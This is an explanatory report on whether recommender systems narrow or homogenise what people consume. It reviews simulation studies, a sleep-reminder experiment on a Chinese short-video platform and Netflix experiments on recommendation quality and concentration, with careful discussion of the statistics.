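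Three of the recommenders learned from past consumption. One showed how many people had chosen each item, one gave more weight to the choices of similar users, and one showed both figures. Compared with no recommendations, all three greatly reduced the diversity between users but barely changed the average diversity of each user's own consumption.

This happened because most users have tastes near the middle of the scale, so items in the middle collect the most views. For a viewer whose taste is at 6, a video at 5 is five points better than a video of equal quality at 0. But the video at 0 has far more views, and a viewer who can't see quality directly may take those views as a sign of much higher quality. The recommender therefore pulls people with unusual tastes towards the middle.

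The average for within-user diversity combines two opposite changes. People with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range of items, while people with unusual tastes consumed a wider range because they added popular items to their usual choices. A platform could therefore report no change in average individual diversity even though it had changed for most users.

Accurate information about genre helped people find items close to their tastes, so each person's consumption became narrower and differed more from other people's. In this model, the popularity-based recommenders weaken filter bubbles by making people more alike, while a recommender that matches people to genres well strengthens the bubbles.

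Anwar and colleagues also tested two alternatives. One compared an item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre, which made users more alike but widened what each one consumed. The other promoted high-quality items away from the middle, which increased diversity both within and between users. But it left users about as well off as having no recommendations, so they lost the help in finding high-quality items that the popularity-based recommenders gave them.

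### Two simulated years of shopping and music

Anwar and colleagues invented their users' tastes, whereas *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by Barlacchi and colleagues, starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The records show what people bought or played rather than how they rated it (implicit feedback), which is closer to what video platforms learn from. The music items are artists, and the shopping items appear to be kinds of product, such as coffee, so shoppers who overlap did not necessarily buy the same brand.

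The researchers trained eight algorithms on the early months of each dataset and then simulated two years of choices. Each simulated user was active on the same days as the real person they were modeled on and chose the same number of items. For each choice, the user either took something from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The chance of using the list was 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%, depending on the run. The researchers retrained the algorithms every simulated month and ran each combination five times.

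Only SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 more than doubled the overlap between shoppers who relied entirely on recommendations. In the accuracy tests before the simulation, they recommended only about 2%, 7% and 4% of the shopping catalogue across all users, while the other five algorithms recommended between 39% and 71%. It makes sense that people became more alike when they all chose from the same few dozen products. On the music data, DCN-V2 covered the least of the catalogue and produced the largest rise in overlap, though that rise was modest.

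Sales concentration, measured with the Gini coefficient, followed a similar pattern. The coefficient is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Under SpectralCF, it rose from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with total reliance. In one example, coffee sales were 36% higher at 80% reliance than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to earlier purchases, also increased sales of less popular products.

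Music changed much less. Popular artists gained few new listeners, and their extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to them. Averaged across the algorithms, overlap between listeners even fell slightly as they relied more on recommendations.

Barlacchi and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure individual diversity, which makes that result easy to misread. The coefficient measures how evenly someone divides their choices among the items they have chosen, regardless of how many items there are. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each gets 0, the most even score possible. Someone who plays one artist 50 times and 50 others once each gets 0.48, and so counts as less diverse. The HHI would rank them the other way round, at 0.50 and 0.26.

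The researchers call the apparent gain in individual diversity from heavier reliance on the recommender "illusory", because diversity fell over time at every level of reliance. That word is too strong, since diversity also fell among users who ignored the recommender. At the end of the two years, people who relied on it more had still divided their choices more evenly than people who relied on it less.

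The rise in overlap between shoppers over time calls for similar caution, because histories overlap more as they grow. If two people each pick a random 10% of a catalogue, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.05. If each picks 50%, it is about 0.33, although neither has influenced the other. Comparing users at the same date avoids most of this problem.

### When watching changes taste

In the simulations described so far, the recommender changes what people choose but not what they like. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, studied what could happen if exposure also changes taste.

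Their recommender gives each item a score for each user. A score of zero means a 50% predicted chance that the user will like the item, and positive scores mean a higher chance. The model assumes that users are more likely to like an item than predicted if its score is positive, and less likely if it is negative. With the researchers' formula and a moderately impressionable user, an item with a predicted chance of 62% has a true chance of 79%. The recommender corrects its underestimate by raising the score, which further raises the user's true chance of liking the item. An item with a predicted chance of 38% has a true chance of 21%, so its score falls.

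Each correction creates a new error in the same direction. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the scores stay fixed only if they are all zero, and that any small leaning moves them away from that point. In simulations with film and song ratings, the items that best matched a user's initial leanings came to make up most of the recommendations. This happened faster when the recommender favoured its top-scoring items more strongly.

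The proof shows what follows from this assumption, but not whether real people behave this way. It is also about how varied each person's viewing is, not whether different people's viewing becomes more alike. If one viewer starts with a slight leaning towards football and another with a slight leaning away from it, amplification strengthens both leanings and makes the two viewers less alike.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who had been shown borderline nudity, which Facebook permits, in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated group gradually saw fewer of these videos than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions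 rose by up to 2%.

This is good evidence that some people were seeing more of this material than was best even for engagement. It doesn't test whether exposure changes taste, because the treatment reduced how much of it people saw. To test that, Facebook could have ended the treatment, shown both groups the same videos and checked whether the treated group was less interested in the borderline ones.

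### What simulations are good for

A simulation lets researchers change one thing and hold everything else constant, over much longer periods than most platforms would run an experiment. Chaney and colleagues could compare a recommender trained once with one trained repeatedly, using identical users for both. They also knew each user's true tastes, which viewing logs don't record.

Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a model. In the 1950s, American army engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the real bay, and used it to assess a proposed dam. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't resemble any city, shows that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Most recommender simulations are closer to Schelling's model, so they are better at showing that a mechanism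 can work than at predicting how strong it is on YouTube.

The size of the effect in these simulations depends heavily on how the simulated users choose. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated users who each picked at random from a list of 30 recommendations in each of 50 rounds, with the algorithms retrained between rounds. Across four datasets, nearly all the algorithms concentrated on fewer items over time. Because these users have no preferences within the list, the concentration must come from the algorithms. But random choice also leaves out users who would resist the concentration by skipping popular items they dislike, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect may be stronger or weaker in practice.

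Some newer simulations replace the choice formula with a language model that plays the user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona and a memory. This may produce more realistic behaviour, but the assumptions about choice are harder to inspect in a language model than in a formula. *PersonaAct* (2026) adds that simulated users who work only from text miss the images and sounds that matter for short videos. For the same reason, text-only simulated users would be a poor way to study thumbnails.

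The strongest case for simulation is that the other methods also have serious problems. The Princeton researchers behind T-RECS argue in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* that users, creators and algorithms change together over years, so no one can observe the same platform without its recommender. Researchers who study real platforms therefore tend to ask narrower questions. One study of Facebook found that the news feed algorithm did much less than users' own choices to limit the opposing views they saw. The Princeton team accepts that result but points out that the study covers a single period and doesn't account for how earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices.

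They conclude that researchers need simulations as well as audits, observational studies and interviews. That need justifies running simulations but doesn't make their numbers more reliable. Experiments on real platforms can supply some of the missing numbers, including the effect of retraining on a Chinese short-video platform and changes in concentration at Netflix.

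## A sleep-reminder experiment on a Chinese short-video platform

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people off the app late at night. In a randomised test, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group the campaign targeted. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), who analysed the test, think the recommender learned from how people responded to the campaign's videos and then gave them more engaging feeds. If so, the test measures the size of a feedback loop that simulations could only show to be possible. Luo and colleagues measured how much people watched and which categories they saw, but not clickbait or homogenisation.

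### One extra video, at most

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos, most under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group and the other 90% to a control group. From 29 April to 6 May, when a treated user opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small constant to the score of each reminder video. This boost could put a reminder in the feed in place of another video, but didn't guarantee that one would appear. The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared.

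Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. Reminders reached 18.48% of the treated users and 2.26% of the controls, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking.

About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. Among them, reminders reached almost the same share of each group (1.87% and 1.78%), and the two groups watched about the same amount. This is a useful check because the boost couldn't have affected these people directly.

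### How much more people watched

During the campaign, the treatment group spent 2.18% more total time on the app than the control group. This figure and the 14.75% for night use are intent-to-treat effects, so they average over everyone in the treatment group, including the four-fifths who never got a reminder. The platform's typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day.

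Luo and colleagues also followed the users for eight weeks after the campaign. These estimates use each person's weekly total, so the figures for the campaign week differ slightly from the daily ones.

| | Total use | Night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.07% | +13.82% |
| Week 1 | +0.86% | +6.93% |
| Week 4 | +0.94% | +4.95% |
| Week 6 | +0.85% | +4.80% |
| Week 8 | No clear effect | +3.60% |

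The daily figures look more precise than they are. They come from 1.6 million observations, one per user per day, and the reported standard errors are about what you would get if all of those were independent. But somebody who watches for three hours on Monday will probably watch a lot on Tuesday too. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring this makes results look too certain. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the adjustment should follow how the experimenters assigned the treatment. Here the platform assigned whole users, so all eight days from one user should be treated as one cluster.

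Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case. If each user contributes m observations and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With eight days and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so the standard error is about 2.1 times as large (the square root of 4.5).

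The weekly estimates avoid this problem because each user contributes only one number to each. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2% to 2.9% for total use in the campaign week and 12.0% to 15.6% for night use. Both intervals exclude zero, so the main result holds. The night effect in week 8 also holds, with an interval of about 1.8% to 5.4%. The later effects on total use are less certain, and only those in weeks 3, 4 and 5 are significant at the 5% level.

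### The people the boost reached

Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who got a reminder because of the boost. For them, total use rose by 13.51% and night use by 92.85%.

These figures come from the same data. The boost raised the share of users who got a reminder by 16.22 percentage points. If it affected only these extra users, they account for the whole difference between the groups, and an average rise of 2.18% across everyone means a rise of about 2.18 / 0.1622, or 13.4%, for them. The published 13.51% uses a slightly lower baseline. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, because it applies only to people whose exposure the experiment changed.

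The 92.85% increase is relative to roughly the average late-night viewing for the whole sample, a third of whom had none. It doesn't mean that the people the boost reached nearly doubled their own late-night viewing. They were on the app in the small hours, so they probably watched much more than average at that time of night. If they normally watched twice the average, the same increase would be about 46% of their usual amount.

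The 13.51% increase is also hard to believe because, on typical use of 1.8 hours a day, it means more than 14 extra minutes a day after a single boosted showing of a video less than half a minute long. That figure is an average over all eight days. Someone who got the reminder on the fifth night had four days without any effect, so their increase afterwards would have to be even larger.

### A slightly different feed

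The treatment group's feeds changed in categories unrelated to sleep. The table shows each category's share of the videos recommended to the control group, and how much higher or lower that share was for the treatment group.

| | Share for controls | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
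| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes are relative, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to 4.07%. In a feed of 400 videos a day, about average for this platform, that is roughly three more game videos every five days and one fewer book video every eight days. Some categories made up a smaller share of recommendations even though the number of videos shown from them didn't fall. For example, treated users got 1.42% more current-affairs videos than controls during the campaign, because they scrolled through more videos overall.

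These averages can't show whether people's viewing became more or less alike, because that depends on whether the extra game videos went to people who already watched a lot of them.

Oddly, games gained more than celebrity entertainment, the category closest to the reminders. The gain also held steady for two months while the effect on viewing time faded. A difference between the groups that existed before the campaign could produce the same pattern, and the published balance checks cover demographics and viewing time but not the categories watched. A separate test offers some reassurance, because it found no systematic change in the first video of each session on the campaign's first day. But one day of first videos is a small sample for detecting changes this slight. Comparing the categories each group watched in the week before the campaign would be a better check.

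### Forced exploration

Recommenders can learn about a taste by exploring, which means showing people videos whose appeal to them is uncertain. Su and colleagues describe exploration as the way to break the feedback loop. Luo and colleagues call the sleep campaign "forced exploration" because the boost made the recommender show something it would normally have ranked too low to appear.

According to the researchers, the platform had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrity videos and related entertainment. It rarely showed these users such videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced that evidence, and the recommender then changed what it showed them.

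Their model represents a group's taste as its ideal share of one kind of video in the feed. Suppose that share is 0.6, but the platform estimates it at 0.2 and sets the feed accordingly. After each period, the platform moves its estimate part of the way towards what the new data suggest, and it moves further when the data are more informative.

1. Ordinary viewing includes few of these videos, so the estimate moves only a tenth of the way, from 0.2 to 0.24.
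2. The platform changes the feed only when the estimate has moved by more than, say, 0.1. It therefore leaves the feed at 0.2.
3. A campaign supplies better data, and the estimate moves halfway, to 0.4.
4. That is a large enough move, so the platform changes the feed to 0.4 and keeps it there after the campaign.

The model scores the match between feed and taste as 1 minus the square of the gap between them. Here, the score rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and people watch more. Luo and colleagues call the range in which the platform does nothing an "inaction zone", though they don't claim to have observed one. The zone's width represents anything that stops a platform from changing its recommendations after every small signal.

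Other evidence also suggests that recommenders neglect some tastes. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a live test in which a language model suggested interests to a recommender, some summarising what a user already watched and some exploring beyond it. Videos retrieved for the exploratory interests were shown 40.91% less often, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they were shown. This fits an undersupplied taste, but it could also be a selection effect. If the ranker scores unfamiliar videos lower, only the most promising ones are shown.

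It is harder to explain how the recommender could learn so much about one person from one reminder. Across the whole platform, the boost must have produced millions of extra showings, which is plenty of data. But the platform trains on data from all its users, so what it learned from those showings would tend to affect the control group's recommendations too. A lasting gap between the groups needs something specific to the treated users, such as a change in each person's viewing history. One response to a short video is a tiny part of that history, so it would have little effect unless it led to slightly different recommendations, which led to different responses, and so on for weeks.

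### Other ways to explain the result

The reminders might have changed people directly. Luo and colleagues consider several versions of this:

- Persuasion would mean that the celebrities made late-night entertainment seem more appealing. The effect should then fade once the videos stop.
- Novelty would mean that people enjoyed the reminders because they were unusual. The extra viewing should then be mostly of the reminders themselves.
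- Implicit advertising would mean that seeing a celebrity made people want more celebrity videos and similar entertainment.

The lasting effect on night use and the changes across many categories count against simple persuasion and novelty, but they don't rule out a change of habit. Someone who gets used to staying up in the first week of May may still be doing it in June. By weeks 7 and 8, there was a clear effect on night use but not on total use, as you might expect from later bedtimes. If the recommender had instead discovered a neglected taste, it could have used it during the day too. But this platform's ranker takes the time of day into account, so it may have learned something specific about the night.

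To test the advertising explanation, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

The researchers attribute changes in how many videos users are offered to the recommender, and changes in the share they play to the users themselves. During the campaign, treated users were offered 7.28% more game videos than controls and played 9.96% more. Most of the increase in plays came from being offered more videos, and the rest from users playing about 2.5% more of what they were offered.

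Across 38 categories, recommendations rose most in the categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in its fans' feeds. People also played a larger share of the videos recommended to them in almost every category, but this increase had no clear relation to a category's link with celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues argue that advertising would have raised the share mainly in related categories, while a recommender that had become better at matching videos to people could raise it in all of them.

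This is useful evidence, but the split can't fully separate the two explanations, because the videos offered depend on what viewers watch. Suppose a reminder did work as an advertisement and made someone want more celebrity videos. They would watch a few more, and the recommender would then offer more. The extra videos would probably include some weaker ones, which would hold down the share the viewer played. The data would show a large change in recommendations and a small change in the share played, even though the viewer's taste had changed first.

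The researchers also consider whether the celebrities made people like the platform more in general. They point out that viewing of live streams, which the experiment didn't alter, hardly changed. But the weekly estimate for live streams has a 95% interval of about −2% to +3%, so a rise as large as the one in total use is still possible.

A further test divides users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been getting before the campaign. If the recommender was correcting a mistake, the effect should be largest for users whose earlier data gave some, but not conclusive, evidence of a taste for celebrity videos. The share of celebrity videos in the feed did rise most for users with moderate earlier exposure, by 1.13% and 1.71% in the second and third groups, compared with roughly zero in the group with the most exposure. However, the differences between these groups aren't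 statistically significant, even with standard errors that are probably too small.

A direct test would give reminders to two random groups of viewers and leave one group's responses out of the recommender's training data. If only the group whose responses were included kept watching more, the recommender's learning would be the cause. If both groups did, the reminders would have changed the viewers themselves. Without such a test, forced exploration is a plausible but unproven explanation of the increase.

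### Is an effect this large plausible?

Luo and colleagues note that the boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a treated user got in a day. The share over the full eight days was much smaller, at most one video in about 3,200, because the boost ended after one showing. It also brought a reminder to only about one treated user in six. If each of those users got a single extra reminder, the boost changed about one in 20,000 of the treatment group's recommendations.

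Engineers who redesign a whole ranking system usually gain much less than 2.18%. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) reports that a new algorithm typically raises watch time on Kwai, a short-video app, by 0.1% to 0.2%, and presents a gain of 0.291% as a success. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a new re-ranking model raised time on the app by 0.351% on Kuaishou, a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. *UniFormer* (2026) reports gains from a new ranking model of 0.102% on Kuaishou and 0.260% on a lighter version of the app.

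The sleep reminders therefore seem to have had about six times the effect of the best of these upgrades to the app as a whole. This is possible, because engineers had already tuned the systems they were upgrading, while the reminders may have supplied information that tuning could not. But Su and colleagues say that ordinary tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or a fall, because the system gives up some safe choices to learn. A large immediate gain from one showing would be unusual even for a successful exploration programme.

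Some of the extra night use could come from people who put the phone down without closing the app, since videos on this platform replay until the user scrolls. This can't explain the whole increase, because treated users also played more videos in most categories.

The random assignment and the weekly estimates make it likely that the campaign increased late-night viewing. The size of the increase is less certain until this platform or another repeats the test.

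### When both groups train the same model

The comparison between treated users and controls may also miss part of the effect, because both groups' behaviour trained the same recommender. If the recommender learned from treated users' responses that a certain comedian was popular, it could recommend the comedian to controls as well. Ideally, researchers would compare a platform where everyone is eligible for the boost with one where nobody is.

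Suppose the shared model learns from the campaign, and this adds one minute a day to everyone's viewing, while treated users' own histories add another two minutes to theirs. The campaign would have added three minutes for treated users and one for controls, but the experiment would show only the two-minute difference.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error "symbiosis bias". In the simplest version of their model, each group's data help both algorithms equally, and

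error in the estimate = benefit of control users' data − benefit of treated users' data.

If the treated users' data add 1.5 minutes of viewing a day and the controls' data add 1 minute, the estimate is half a minute too low. If the controls' data add more than the treated users' data, the estimate is too high.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this on a large recommender. In the experiment, some countries received more recommendations of newly published content, while others kept the old system. Viewing of new content also rose in the control countries, especially where people watched much the same things as people in the treated countries. The countries differed in other ways, so the pattern is suggestive but doesn't measure the bias exactly.

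Sharing data can even make a test favour the algorithm that would do worse if the platform gave it to everyone. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied an algorithm that always picks whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a bad option after some early bad luck. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it benefits from the exploration, while the other algorithm gets the poorer results that come from trying weaker options.

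Luo and colleagues argue that interference makes their estimates too low, since anything the shared model learned would have moved the controls in the same direction as the treatment group. This is reasonable if what the model learned helped both groups. But if the model applied what it learned from people awake at 1 a.m. to people who dislike that kind of entertainment, controls might have watched less, and the estimates would be too high. Luo and colleagues also expect the interference to be small, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and the boost changed so few recommendations.

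Keeping the two groups' data apart would remove this bias, but each algorithm would then have less data to learn from and might perform worse for that reason alone, as *BAFF* (2026) explains in the context of online advertising. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training each algorithm on all the data but giving more weight to examples that its own group was likely to produce. Assigning whole cities or countries to one group or the other would also help, if people in different places watch different things.

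Li, Wang and Wang suggest a simpler check for platforms that introduce a change in stages. If the new algorithm looks better in the comparison but average performance across all users falls as more of them get it, the comparison probably favors the wrong algorithm. For the sleep reminders, the platform could have raised the treated share from 10% to 50% and tracked late-night viewing in the control group. A rise beyond any seasonal change would suggest that the shared model was applying what it had learned from treated users to the controls.

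## Netflix experiments on recommendation quality and concentration

In a large 2025 experiment, Netflix withheld two months of recommender updates from a random group of subscribers. Total viewing was slightly less concentrated on hits among subscribers who got the updates. A second study uses a statistical model to estimate what would happen if Netflix went back to much cruder recommendations. Neither study compares different people's viewing histories, so they offer little evidence on whether recommendations make people's viewing more alike.

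Netflix had known for years that its recommender might favour hits. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) reported that the recommender influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. They described a "strong positive feedback loop" that favoured heavily watched titles, and most of the company's models did not account for it. Netflix's main ranking algorithm also worked better when engineers combined personal signals with a good deal of overall popularity.

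### Two months of updates

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a 60-day holdback experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. The control group kept the version of the recommender in use at the start. The treatment group, like most Netflix members, received updates as engineers released them.

Netflix made twelve major updates, most of them near the start. Some added new rankers for particular rows of the homepage. Others changed the data the models used, how engineers built the models, or the weight given to each predicted outcome. Netflix had already tested each update separately and judged that it improved the service.

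| Outcome | Treatment compared with control |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The HHI squares each title's share, so it mostly reflects the biggest hits. If every hit lost 0.6% of its share, a show with 5% of all plays would drop to 4.97%, and the HHI would fall by about 1.2%. For recommendations, the same calculation gives a loss of about 2.9%, which would take a show from 5% of recommendations to 4.86%. Plays probably changed less than recommendations because people also search for hits, hear about them from friends and continue series they have already started.

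The 0.37% increase in viewing would be about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours a day. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025) put total viewing at over 95 billion hours for those six months, so the same increase across all viewers would be about 350 million hours.

Each person's viewing became more diverse, measured by the number of different titles they played. That number grew faster than their viewing hours, so they spent about 0.8% less time on each title on average. They didn't necessarily watch a wider range of subjects, because the extra titles could all have been crime dramas.

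The HHI for plays is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title, and in these experiments it fell by 1.2%. With millions of viewers, the two plays are almost certainly by different people, so the HHI partly reflects how alike people's viewing is. But viewers can become more or less alike without any change in the HHI, as in the earlier example of cooking and football, so Netflix would have to compare people's histories to measure homogenisation.

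### From hits to middling titles

To see which titles gained, Aridor and colleagues ranked them by plays and divided them into the top 5%, the middle 45% and the bottom 50%. They then calculated each group's share of each person's recommendations and plays. Both recommendations and plays shifted from the top group to the middle one, while the bottom half's share barely changed. Within the top 5%, the most popular titles lost the most.

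The ranking of titles used plays from both the treatment and control groups, so the updates could have affected it. The researchers repeated the analysis with titles ranked only by the control group's plays and found the same pattern.

At Netflix, at least in 2025, moderately popular titles gained from better recommendations. Some economists had expected better search and recommendations to help hits and niche titles at the expense of everything in between.

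People also seemed to find the new recommendations more useful. They played 0.47% more per visit, and the share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. The number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes (or in full, if shorter) on the first day of viewing rose by 1.3%, and they gave 0.57% more thumbs up.

It is less clear that the average title suited viewers better. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs up, while other measures showed no clear change. One likely reason is that the updates led people to try extra titles, and someone's tenth choice of the month usually appeals to them less than their first. When Aridor and colleagues tried to allow for this, they couldn't tell whether the new choices were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

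### Why the middle gains

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift as a weakening of popularity bias. In their model, a title's value to a viewer is its general popularity plus that viewer's personal taste for it. The recommender knows the popularity but has only a noisy signal of the taste, and the signal is noisier for titles with less viewing data. It therefore scores each title as

score = popularity + w × signal,

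where w is how far it trusts the signal, from 0 to 1. The formula for w is

w = ασ² / (1 + ασ²).

Here σ² is how much tastes vary between people, and α is the precision of the signal, which is the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title.

Suppose one viewer would love a moderately popular drama, another would love an obscure documentary, and neither especially likes the current hit. Let σ² be 1 and the amounts of data be 9 for the hit, 1 for the drama and 0.1 for the documentary. The table shows what happens when the quality of the technology doubles from 1 to 2, an improvement exaggerated to make the effect easier to see.

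| | Popularity | Taste signal | w before | Score before | w after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Drama | 2 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| Documentary | 1 | 3 | 0.09 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

At first, the recommender offers both viewers the hit, even though one would prefer the drama and the other the documentary. After the improvement, the first viewer gets the drama, but the second still gets the hit because the documentary starts too far behind and the recommender has too little data on it for a reliable signal. The technology would have to be more than twenty times as good as it was originally for the recommender to offer the documentary.

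The model can also explain why people watched more. Some viewers who would have ignored the hit and turned off the television watch the drama instead.

In the simple version of their model, Aridor and colleagues assume that better technology helps middling titles more than niche ones. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it against others. Some updates changed how much weight the recommender gave to different outcomes, so they may have slightly changed what it was optimized for as well as improving its predictions. Netflix tested each update separately, so it could check whether the ones that only improved accuracy also shifted viewing towards middling titles.

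*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) uses a simple model to show that poor data don't always favour the majority. Suppose 90 out of 100 viewers prefer mainstream titles and 10 prefer niche ones, and a platform shows each viewer the kind they are more likely to prefer. If the platform knows nothing about individual viewers, it shows everyone mainstream titles. If its measurements are equally error-prone for both groups, niche titles get at most 10% of recommendations.

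But suppose the platform can identify 80 of the mainstream viewers and can't tell the other 10 from the 10 niche viewers. Each of those 20 people is equally likely to prefer either kind of title, so the platform could reasonably show niche titles to all of them. Better data would then cut the niche share from 20% to 10%. Whether a better recommender makes viewing less concentrated therefore depends on which viewers' tastes it previously got wrong.

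### Going back to cruder recommendations

The holdback compares two versions of a modern recommender, two months apart. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated the effect of much larger changes by building a model of how people choose what to watch. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from around 7,000 titles.

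Each day, a viewer in the model picks one title or watches nothing. A title's appeal is the viewer's taste for it, which the model infers from their watch history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and where it appears on the homepage. The chance of choosing a title is

exp(its appeal) / (1 + the sum of exp(appeal) over all titles),

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

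Suppose exp(appeal) is 0.02 for one show and adds up to 0.98 for all the others, and watching nothing counts as 1. The chance of choosing the show is then 0.02 / 2, or 1%. If a recommendation adds 1.1 to the show's appeal, exp(appeal) triples to 0.06, and the chance rises to 0.06 / 2.04, or 2.9%. About half of that increase comes from people who would have watched another title, and half from people who would have watched nothing.

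Zielnicki and colleagues then replaced Netflix's recommendations with three alternatives: a random list, a list of the most popular titles that was the same for everyone, and recommendations from matrix factorisation, the basis of Netflix's recommender around 2015. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day.

| Recommendations | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Equivalent number of equally watched titles (current system = 100) |
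|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −16% | −2.5% | 103 |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | 70 |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | 73 |

Netflix's current recommender therefore concentrates viewing slightly compared with random recommendations, and spreads it out a great deal compared with a list of hits.

The Gini coefficient changed by only −0.7% with random recommendations, −0.1% with popular titles and +1.1% with matrix factorisation, probably because most of the 7,000 titles have small audiences under any system. Researchers who reported only the Gini coefficient could have concluded that the choice of recommender makes little difference to concentration.

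The matrix-factorisation result may not describe Netflix's old system accurately, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor said only that recommenders from ten years ago may have made audiences cluster around fewer titles.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had described that system more favourably. They reported that personalisation made the "effective catalog size" about four times larger. For personalised recommendations, they calculated that size from how viewing was spread across positions in each person's ranking, not across titles, so the increase doesn't mean that people watched four times as many titles. A perfect recommender that always put the right title first would score 1, the lowest possible value, even if everyone watched something different.

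The engagement gain also looks large compared with the holdback result. Aridor and colleagues note that a 0.21% increase in days with a play is about 5% of the 4% loss from returning to matrix factorisation. At that rate, Netflix would have made the whole improvement in a little over three years, but it took about ten. The updates in early 2025 may have been unusually good, or the gains from successive updates may partly overlap. The 4% may also be too low, as Zielnicki and colleagues suspect, because people would trust a worse recommender less.

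The simulations also hold taste fixed. The model learned people's tastes from viewing that Netflix's recommendations had already influenced, so if years of recommendations helped make a show famous, the model's estimates of taste include some of the effect of that fame. The small difference between random recommendations and the current system is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop has had little effect over the years.

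### Taste, targeting and exposure

People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than people who aren't, partly because Netflix chooses who gets the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to split this difference into three parts.

The numbers below are invented to match the published percentages. They show how many people out of 100,000 would watch a particular title on a given day.

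| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 34 | 102 | 68 |
| Viewers Netflix targets | 547 | 1,034 | 487 |

The gap to explain is 1,034 − 34 = 1,000, the difference between targeted viewers who get a recommendation and average viewers who don't.

- Prior taste accounts for 547 − 34 = 513, or 51.3%. Targeted viewers were already more likely to watch the title.
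- Exposure accounts for 68, or 6.8%. This is what a recommendation adds for an average viewer.
- Targeting accounts for 487 − 68 = 419, or 41.9%. This is how much more a recommendation adds for targeted viewers than for average ones.

About half the gap would therefore exist even if Netflix didn't recommend the title. The recommendation causes the other half, almost entirely because Netflix shows the title to the right people.

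A recommendation roughly triples an average viewer's chance of watching a title. Exposure still accounts for only 6.8% of the gap in this split because the chance without a recommendation is so low.

Taste and targeting are also less separate than the percentages suggest. The model gives everyone the same bonus for a given title in a given spot, but that bonus raises the chance of watching more for someone who was already tempted than for someone with no interest. So the part attributed to targeting also comes largely from differences in taste, and the researchers didn't separately measure how easily recommendations sway each person.

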